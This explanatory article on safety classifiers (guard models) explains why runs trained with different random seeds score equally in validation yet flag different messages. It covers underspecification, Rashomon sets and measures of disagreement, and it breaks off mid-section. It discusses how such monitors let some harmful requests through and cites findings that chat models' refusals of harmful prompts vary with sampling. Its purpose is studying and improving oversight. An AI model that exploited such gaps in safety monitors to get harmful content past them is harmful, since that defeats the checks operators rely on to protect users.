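# Seed-to-seed disagreement among equally accurate safety classifiers

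## Safety classifiers, random seeds and validation accuracy

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies run one alongside a chatbot's language model to filter users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. Developers train guard models on labelled examples. Training involves many random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. If a developer trains the same guard model twice on the same data and changes only the seed, the two models can score equally well in testing and still flag different messages.

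According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), most commercial deployments of language models now have one guard for inputs and another for outputs. Outputs need their own guard because some harmless-looking requests lead to harmful answers. The paper's example is a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

### From message to flag

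Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is one such system. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a general language model with 7 billion parameters, meaning that they continued its training on a narrower task. The guard receives a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, and the format for the answer. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. In their worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot advises going to the zoo and stealing one. The correct labels are "safe" for the question and "unsafe" for the reply, which falls under criminal planning.

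A language model computes a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next, and Llama Guard's numerical score comes from the probability of the first token of its answer. Other guards get their score from a classification head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability. HaloGuard 2.0 has such a head and computes a new score at every token of a reply, so an application can cut the reply off midway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind that need even less computation. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the chat model's internal activations, which the chat model computes anyway.

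In the last step, the guard flags the input if its score is above a threshold. If the tiger reply scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.5, the guard flags it, and the application then refuses, stops the reply or sends the case to a human reviewer. The operator sets the threshold according to which errors they are willing to accept. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the thresholds for one prompt filter range from 0.03, which blocks more prompts and raises more false alarms, to 0.50, which lets more harmful prompts through. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) uses a refusal threshold of 0.43 for Bangla-language prompts, with a second setting of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only at the second setting.

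Some guards have more elaborate rules. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply when a single token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Each of these rules still applies a threshold to a continuous score, so a small shift, such as from 0.42 to 0.44, can change the outcome for a message close to the threshold but not for one far from it.

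### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

Developers test a guard by running it on messages whose correct labels they know and counting the results. The invented counts below are for a guard tested on 1,000 messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 18 | 882 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the guard labels correctly, here 972 of 1,000, or 97.2%. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%.

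False alarm and miss rates apply only at a particular threshold and need careful calculation. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines a set of simple text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. For one guardrail, the published code gave a false alarm rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5 because it interpolated between neighbouring thresholds. Direct counting gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 negative examples (1.5%) and 4 misses among 1,495 positive ones.

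Accuracy alone can make a guard look better than it is, because harmful messages are usually rare. In the test set of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.56% of the 6,998 prompt-and-reply pairs are harmful, so a guard that never flagged anything would be 96.4% accurate while missing every harmful pair. Misses and false alarms also differ in importance. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack because they wanted the probes almost never to fire on everyday requests. Two guards with equal accuracy may therefore differ in a way an operator cares about, if one misses more harmful messages and the other raises more false alarms. Even guards with the same accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm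 rate may miss different messages, which those figures would not show.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back some labelled examples for testing. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues randomly split 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, using three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation. Developers often hold out two sets: a validation set, which they use to compare versions and choose settings such as the threshold, and a test set for the final measurement. Validation accuracy is the model's accuracy on the validation set.

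A validation score estimates how well a classifier will perform on more messages of the same kind. It is a less reliable guide to performance on live traffic, where a distribution shift (a difference between the inputs in development and those in use) can change the error rates. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter tuned to a false alarm rate of 1%, which sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. If the true rate is 1.5%, the analysts get 750.

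### What the seed controls

Most guard models are fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, and every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights. The runs produce different models because the training software uses random numbers. The computer generates these numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers and, if the rest of the computation is exactly repeatable, the same model.

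Some of those draws set the starting weights of the classification head, a layer that the pretrained model lacks and that the software fills with small random numbers. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) worked with BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, and the random layer held 2,048 of them, or 0.0006%. Other draws shuffle the training examples. The model adjusts its weights after each small batch, so the order determines which examples affect it early and which late. The seed also governs dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. Dodge and colleagues set dropout to 10%. They gave the head and the example order separate seeds, ran every combination, and found that the two contributed about equally to the spread in validation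 scores.

What the random seed controls depends on the classifier's design. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained toxicity classifiers, which detect abusive or hateful text. The seed set the classification head's starting weights and the order of the training data. Llama Guard gives its answers in its base model's existing vocabulary, so it needs no new head. Its training has other random steps. Inan and colleagues dropped a random selection of unviolated categories from the instructions and shuffled the category numbers from one example to the next.

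Developers seldom check what a different seed would have produced. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because each fine-tuning run takes so much compute. Probes are an exception because they take little compute to train, and Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs with 100 seeds.

"Seed" can also mean a sampling seed. A trained chat model usually picks each next token at random, in proportion to its probabilities, and the sampling seed fixes those picks. Temperature controls how far they stray from the most likely token. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four chat models 876 harmful prompts, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the outcome changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Some of those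 changes arose because the language model that graded the answers occasionally gave identical texts different grades.

The weights of the four chat models stayed the same throughout, so this randomness differs from the randomness between training runs. An operator can see it by asking the same question again. A guard that takes its score directly from a probability gives practically the same score every time, and the operator can't learn by asking again what a guard trained from another seed would have done.

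### When several models score the same

Researchers use three terms when many different models do equally well. One refers to the training procedure, another to the collection of models, and the third to the models' conflicting labels.

A training procedure is underspecified when many different models fit the training data and score equally well on validation. Something incidental, such as the random seed, then determines which of these models the procedure returns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which can have many solutions. In tests on image recognition, medical prediction and language tasks, they found that models with equivalent validation scores could behave very differently on inputs unlike the training data.

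The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a stated margin of a reference model's. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Nobody can list every member of the set for a large neural network, so Gomez and colleagues sampled it by training with many seeds and discarding the runs whose error fell outside the margin.

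Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give conflicting predictions on the same input. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes it from a milder case, in which the models agree on every prediction and differ only in which input features they rely on. A large Rashomon set therefore does not guarantee conflict, and researchers have to measure whether and how often its members disagree. Gomez and colleagues did this for toxicity classifiers and found such conflicts.

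Calling classifiers "equally accurate" means that any difference in their accuracy is too small for the test to detect. A test set is only a sample, so every score has a margin of error. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set for guard models of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law, labelled by specialists. If a guard gets 90% of a set that size right, its accuracy on all such messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 88.8% to 91.2%. The miss rate is less certain, because only the harmful examples count towards it. A set of 6,998 pairs with 3.56% harmful contains about 249 harmful ones, so a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of nearly four points either way. Comparing two runs on the same examples is usually somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, since both are tested on the same easy and hard cases, but some uncertainty always remains.

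Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart on the test images. When Jordan split those images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with the particular images. The runs still disagreed on individual images. For example, about 36% of them classified one photograph correctly and the rest got it wrong.

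Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and a distribution shift between training and test data, where some seeds really are better than others. The probes may be a case of distribution shift, since Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested them on different kinds of prompts from those in the validation set. Choosing the seed with the best validation score lowered the test error only slightly, while the best seed in hindsight often did much better. Part of that gap comes from choosing in hindsight, since the best of a hundred noisy scores will always look good. These figures are also averages over whole test sets, so they don't show which prompts each probe flagged.

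Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, compared models' individual answers, though on general language tasks and with only five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the five fine-tuned models had similar accuracy, averaging 85% with a spread of about a quarter of a point. But any two of them gave different answers to about 5% of the questions, on average.

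For a guard model, these disagreements would be messages that one run blocks and another lets through. If two runs score the same, which one a company deploys matters little when the disagreements are few and fall on messages that human reviewers would also argue about. It matters much more when they include plainly harmful requests, because the choice of seed then determines which of those requests get past the guard.

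## Why a different seed gives a different classifier

D'Amour and colleagues attribute seed-to-seed differences to underspecification. In a large network, many settings of the weights bring the error close to its minimum, so neither training nor validation gives a reason to prefer any one of them. The setting that training returns depends on details that nobody chose for their effect on the model's behaviour, such as the random starting weights.

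The simplest illustration from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns. One is β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and the other is D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two forecasts start out almost the same, but the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected and the second with less than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

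### Two cues that always occur together

An invented guard model with two inputs shows the same thing in a classifier. The first input, x₁, is 1 if the message contains an alarming word such as "bomb" and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the message asks for instructions and 0 otherwise. The guard computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 4, converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and flags the message if the score is above 0.5. In the training and validation data, every harmful message has both cues and every harmless message has neither.

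Training changes only the weights w₁ and w₂. After each batch, the training rule changes each weight by an amount that depends on the errors in the batch and on that weight's input. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training message, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Suppose run A starts with w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, run B starts with these values swapped, and training raises each weight by 4. Run A ends with w₁ = 4.5 and w₂ = 3.5, and run B ends with w₁ = 3.5 and w₂ = 4.5.

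| Message | Alarming word | Asks for instructions | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I build a bomb?" | Yes | Yes | 0.98, flagged | 0.98, flagged |
| "What a lovely morning." | No | No | 0.02, not flagged | 0.02, not flagged |
| "My grandfather survived a bomb in the war." | Yes | No | 0.62, flagged | 0.38, not flagged |
| "Explain how to break into my neighbour's house." | No | Yes | 0.38, not flagged | 0.62, flagged |

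The validation set contains only messages like the first two. Both runs give these messages the same scores, so they match in accuracy, miss rate, false alarm rate and confidence. Run B classifies the last two messages correctly and run A gets both wrong, but run B would also flag a request for a bread recipe.

In real training data, some messages have one cue without the other. But if these make up one message in 200, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, which is hard to detect with a test set of a few thousand messages.

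Some current guard models react to alarming words. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) lists false alarms on prompts that use "punish" or "burn it down" harmlessly. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on chatbots. The false alarm rate of one guard, Granite, rose from 1.77% on prompts with one such word to 10.62% on prompts with three, while another guard had no false alarms. These results show that alarming words affect some guards, but neither paper compares seeds on these prompts, so it is still unknown how much the effect varies from seed to seed.

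### Failures that every run shares

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a model scores best on the training data by learning the wrong behaviour. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. But when a clinic uses the classifier to help with a diagnosis, the doctors have not yet marked the lesion. A new seed would not help, because any run that reached the best possible score would also use the ink.

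The toy guard would have this problem if labellers had marked every training message containing an alarming word as harmful, including the one about the grandfather. Alarming words would then predict the label better than the request does, and every well-trained run would learn to flag messages that contain them.

Retraining with several seeds helps to distinguish misleading data from underspecification. Misleading data causes a failure in every run, and the developer has to correct the data. If the cause is underspecification, the failure appears in only some runs, and the developer needs examples in which the cues point to different labels. More validation messages from the same source would reveal neither problem, because they would repeat the wrong labels in the first case and lack the necessary examples in the second.

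Underspecification also differs from a failed training run. Dodge and colleagues found that on three of their language tasks, some runs did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Developers can spot such runs immediately in validation and discard them.

### Networks that match in validation and differ elsewhere

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a close equivalent of the two-cue example with real networks. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. A stricter nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(((" fails both, while "))((" passes only the counting rule.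 Every training and validation string either passed both rules or failed both.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy in validation. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings like "))((". Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. The others fell in between. Eighteen of those classified the strings by their first bracket alone. They did not use this rule in validation, where it would have failed badly. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from an early stage of training.

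Settings other than the seed also affected the outcome. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, and a penalty on large weights pushed every single-layer network trained with it towards counting. But with such settings held fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the examples often moved the share of rejected strings by 10 percentage points or more, and by over 90 in the most extreme cases.

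The best-known demonstration on ordinary text is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). It fine-tuned BERT, a small model by today's standards, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

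McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs that share their words but differ in structure. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will label it as an implication. Accuracy on pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, varied greatly with the seed, from 0% to 66.2% across the 100 models, with an average of 19%. All the models did badly on a similar set of pairs with passive sentences, where none got more than 4% right.

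Even on the standard test, any two models gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples on average, and on about 28% of the examples some models were right and others wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues turned this comparison into a protocol. They retrain a model with different seeds, confirm that the validation scores are nearly equal, and then give all the models a stress test, a set of inputs that probes one behaviour. The training procedure counts as underspecified if the stress-test scores vary a lot, validation scores do not predict them, and the differences are too systematic to be noise.

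They applied it to two image classifiers. They trained the first, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The second, BiT, is a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and they fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times from the same starting point, much as developers fine-tune guard models. The stress tests used heavily and artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

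| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |

For ResNet-50, the spread in scores between runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on standard ones. BiT scored far higher on corrupted images on average, but its runs still differed much more on those images than on clean ones. A run's score on standard images was a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones.

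Pairwise disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different labels, averaged over pairs, was also higher on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, than on standard photographs from the same categories. It rose from 25% to 51% for ResNet-50 and from 9% to 25% for BiT. Guards with only two labels should disagree less often than this, because two image classifiers can also disagree when both are wrong.

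Recent models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs of a speech recognition system based on a language model. Their word error rates differed by up to 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. For a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the spreads across three seeds were 0.06 and 2.66 points.

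### How a tiny difference grows

The toy guard preserves the gap it starts with, but a network with several layers can enlarge it enormously. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with the same settings and random numbers, changing only one starting weight in the second run by the smallest amount the computer could store. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

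After one pass through the training data, the two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both models were about 90% accurate again, so their final scores showed little of this divergence. Across 100 runs that differed only by such a change, any two models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied at once.

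The difference grows because each step of training builds on the one before. A changed weight alters the network's outputs very slightly, which alters the measured errors and therefore the adjustment to all the other weights. The next batch starts from weights that differ throughout the network. Each layer also feeds the next, so a change in an early layer affects every later layer. Summers and Dinneen found that the one-bit change altered no test predictions in models without a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

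Researchers often picture training as a descent through a landscape in which height stands for error. Two runs that drift apart early may end in different valleys of equal depth. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* by copying a network at different points in training, slightly changing the weights of one copy, and training both copies on identical batches. They then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the mixtures have higher error than the two networks, a ridge separates them. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a ridge. By 0.5% of the way through, the same small changes had much less effect.

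Randomness after the first moments of training can also affect the result. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting the randomness vary, and the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when it varied from the start. Their randomness continued to the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single small change. Two networks in the same valley can also label individual inputs differently.

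Guard models usually start from a pretrained network, which makes them more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude less sensitive to small perturbations than randomly initialised ones. But language models were less predictable than image models, and on some tasks longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, includes two fine-tuning runs that had the same error score but disagreed on 17 test items.

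Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for valleys among McCoy's 100 BERT models and found two main groups separated by ridges. Models in one group tended to rely on shared words regardless of order, while those in the other were more sensitive to sentence structure. The groups' ordinary validation results differed slightly, but all the scores lay within the same narrow range.

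In a similar experiment on recognising duplicate questions, Juneja and colleagues tracked the models during fine-tuning. Some models near the border between groups switched groups, while those near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it, so longer training would not have brought all the runs into the same group.

The groups differ mainly in the last part of the network. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one McCoy model to the later layers of another. Joining models from different groups barely reduced accuracy if the join came early, but reduced it a lot if the join came after about three quarters of the layers. This suggests the fine-tuned models process a sentence similarly at first and diverge when they turn the result into a label.

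### Which random choices matter most

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues separate the sources of randomness most systematically in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (September 2026). They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the examples, or only the dropout within each pool. In a further pool, they varied all three. They used three datasets of numerical measurements and two of images.

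On the numerical data, the starting weights had the largest effect. For recordings of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, and 0.8 to 1.2 points when only the order or only the dropout varied. Varying the starting weights also produced the most conflicting predictions. On images the differences were small, and no source consistently had the largest effect. The reason for the contrast is unclear because the researchers used a different type of network for each kind of data.

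The image results fit those of Summers and Dinneen, who found pairwise disagreement between 10.5% and 10.7% whichever source of randomness they varied. One source was the tiny rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor repeats a calculation. A developer who fixes every seed can therefore still get a different model unless the software also forces exactly repeatable arithmetic, which slowed training by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's setup.

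These sources overlap, so their effects do not simply add up. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of error among small language models was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. These are rough estimates, with only five models per condition. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in image generators, where varying the starting weights alone produced 67% of the full spread and varying the data order alone produced 51%.

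None of these experiments used guard models. Apicella and colleagues trained networks from entirely random weights, but in a fine-tuned guard, at most the classification head starts from random weights. The closest comparison is therefore the BERT experiment by Dodge and colleagues, in which the head's initial weights and the data order mattered about equally. Some guards, such as Llama Guard, have no new head and so lack one source of randomness. The overlap between the sources' effects suggests that removing one would not reduce disagreement much as long as others remain.

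Apicella and colleagues also checked whether disagreement is higher in pools with more near-equal models. For each pool, they counted the networks within a set margin of the best one and measured arbitrariness, the share of inputs on which at least two of those networks give different labels. On the numerical data, varying the order or the dropout usually left more networks within the margin than varying the starting weights did, but those networks disagreed less.

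The two image datasets show the same pattern. On photographs of clothing, nearly all the networks came within a small margin of the best one, but arbitrariness mostly stayed below 20%. On CIFAR-10, fewer networks came within a small margin of the best, but arbitrariness reached about 50%. Adding models to a set can never lower its arbitrariness, but a large set of similar models can still conflict less than a small set of varied ones.

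## How much disagreement equal accuracy allows

Two guard models with the same accuracy may agree on every input, or they may disagree on up to twice as many inputs as each gets wrong. This follows from simple counting. When there are only two labels, two models disagree on an input exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let e be the error rate of each model and s the share of inputs that both get wrong. Each model is then alone in its mistake on a share e − s of the inputs, so their disagreement is

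d = 2(e − s)

If the models make exactly the same mistakes, s = e and d = 0. If they have no mistakes in common, s = 0 and d = 2e. Two models that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on between 0 and 20% of inputs.

Rearranging the formula gives s/e = 1 − d/(2e), the share of one model's errors that the other repeats. The five models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on yes-or-no reading questions were wrong about 15% of the time, and any two disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Each model therefore repeated about 1 − 5/30, or 83%, of another's errors. If their errors had been unrelated, each model would have repeated only 15% of another's errors, and the two would have disagreed on about 25% of the questions.

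If two models' error rates differ, the share of inputs on which they disagree lies between the difference and the sum of those rates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* states that a model whose error rate is at most ε above a reference model's rate e can disagree with the reference on at most 2e + ε of inputs. These upper limits also hold for more than two labels, because at least one of two disagreeing models must be wrong.

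The more accurate models are, the less they can thus disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in medical image classifiers trained 50 times each, with only the last layer's starting weights changed. On retinal scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and the share with full agreement hardly changed.

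### Four measures of conflict

Measuring conflict among more than two models requires a rule for which models to include. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* includes every model h of a given kind with err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + ε, where h₀ is the reference model and ε is the margin. Gomez and colleagues define the Rashomon set with a proportional margin, err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × err(h₀). If the reference model is wrong 10% of the time and ε is 0.05, the first rule allows error rates up to 15% and the second up to 10.5%.

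Four measures then describe how much the models in the set R conflict on a collection of inputs.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Share of inputs x for which some h in R has h(x) ≠ h₀(x) |
| Discrepancy | Largest share of inputs on which any single h in R differs from h₀ |
| Arbitrariness | Share of inputs x for which some h and h′ in R have h(x) ≠ h′(x) |
| Pairwise disagreement | Share of inputs with h(x) ≠ h′(x), averaged over all pairs h, h′ in R |

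Ambiguity and arbitrariness are equal if the reference model is one of the models being compared. They can differ when the reference is a published model and the models being compared are retrained ones, as in the work of Gomez and colleagues.

An example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* shows how far the measures can diverge. It has 100 inputs with two yes-or-no features, and the correct label is positive only if exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, cannot represent this rule. It can label at most 75 inputs correctly, and four different linear classifiers do so.

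| Features present | Inputs | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| Second only | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| First only | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| Both | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Each classifier is wrong about a different quarter of the inputs. Any two disagree on 50 inputs, which is the maximum possible (2e), so discrepancy and pairwise disagreement are both 50%. But every input gets conflicting labels from some pair, so ambiguity and arbitrariness are both 100%.

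The same paper measured the actual conflict among models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best one. These figures come from a systematic search for the linear classifiers that conflict most. Retraining with new seeds finds only the models that the training procedure returns, so it can greatly underestimate conflict in the full Rashomon set. But the conflict among retrained models is the relevant measure for a developer who will deploy one of them.

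All four measures compare labels, so they count a tiny score change that crosses the threshold and ignore a large one that does not. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore defines versions of ambiguity and discrepancy that count inputs whose scores change by at least a chosen amount. These versions suit guards whose operators may later move the threshold.

### Choosing the margin

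There is no standard value for ε. Gomez and colleagues took theirs from a rule proposed in *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect* (Paes, Cruz and colleagues, 2023), as did Lockfisch and colleagues. The rule uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, a range of true error rates that are compatible with the number of errors in a test. Lockfisch and colleagues apply the rule in three steps.

1. Take the run with the fewest errors on the test set.
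2. Find the upper end of its 95% interval. This is the highest true error rate at which a test would still have a 2.5% chance of showing so few errors.
3. Find the smallest error rate whose own interval starts at or above that point. Runs with fewer errors than this count as equally accurate.

On 1,000 retinal scans, for example, the best of 50 runs of one network got 9.1% wrong, and its interval extends to about 11.1%. The interval for a run with 13.1% wrong starts at about 11.1%, so under the rule all runs between 9.1% and 13.1% count as equally accurate. Results for the same type of network show that this margin depends heavily on the size of the test set.

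| Test set | Images | Lowest error of 50 runs | Error at which a run counts as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 9.6% | 21.8% |
| Retinal scans | 1,000 | 9.1% | 13.1% |
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 5.2% | 6.2% |

On breast ultrasound, the runs differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, and the rule still did not distinguish them. Some of those runs may really be worse, and including them can inflate the measured conflict. For toxicity classifiers, Gomez and colleagues obtained much narrower margins. They kept 35 of 40 runs of one model, with ε at 0.016, and 16 of 20 runs of another, with ε at 0.002.

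The rule is also conservative about declaring a difference, because it ignores that both runs were tested on the same inputs. McNemar's test takes this into account. It uses only the inputs that one run got right and the other got wrong, and measures whether one run was right on more of them than luck would explain. On the retinal scans, all 50 runs counted as equally accurate under the interval rule, but under McNemar's test the best run was indistinguishable from only 9 of the other 49. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since the best of 50 runs is partly lucky. When Lockfisch and colleagues instead used the first run they had trained as the reference, it was indistinguishable from 31 of the other 49.

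### Rare harm hides disagreement

Two very different guards can also look almost identical when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are harmful, and two runs each catch 90 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Each run makes 10 + 99 = 109 errors, so both are 98.91% accurate. They can disagree on at most 218 inputs, so they must agree on at least 97.82%.

If the runs have no errors in common, the counts are as follows.

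| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless inputs | 0 | 99 | 99 | 9,702 |

The two runs flag 298 inputs between them, but both flag only 80 of these (27%). Their 97.82% agreement comes almost entirely from the 9,702 harmless inputs that neither run flags. Adding another 90,000 easy harmless inputs would raise the agreement to 99.78%, but the runs would still disagree on the same 218 inputs.

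Calculating disagreement separately for harmful and harmless inputs avoids this. If the two runs each miss 10% of harmful inputs, they can disagree on up to 20% of them, and if each falsely flags 1% of harmless inputs, they can disagree on up to 2% of those. This calculation requires labels, which live traffic lacks. An operator can still count, from the runs' outputs alone, how many of the inputs flagged by either run were flagged by both.

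### The effect of the number of runs

Arbitrariness rises with the number of models in the comparison. Suppose a share p of all possible runs would flag a particular input. Two independent runs give it different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), and the probability that k runs are not unanimous is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives this probability for three kinds of input.

| Share of runs that flag the input | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 35 runs | 100 runs |
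|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 23% | 40% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An input that only one run in 20 flags will therefore usually count as arbitrary in a study with 35 runs but seldom in a study with two. Even in the two sets of toxicity classifiers that Gomez and colleagues compared, the runs would disagree on such an input 83% of the time in the set of 35 but only 56% of the time in the set of 16.

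Error rates also limit arbitrariness, but only loosely. Runs can conflict on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens on at most k × e of inputs for k runs with error rate e. For 35 guards with an error rate of 1.09%, this limits arbitrariness to 38% of inputs.

Expected pairwise disagreement does not depend on the number of runs, though more runs make the estimate more precise. Pairwise disagreement also reflects how evenly the runs are split, whereas arbitrariness counts a case the same whether one of 35 runs disagrees with the rest or the runs split 17 to 18. Arbitrariness better shows how many people could have received a different decision, as long as the number of runs is reported with it.

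### When disagreement equals error

The formula d = 2(e − s) allows a wide range of disagreement, but real networks often fall near the middle of that range, where d = e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that d and e are equal on average under a certain condition.

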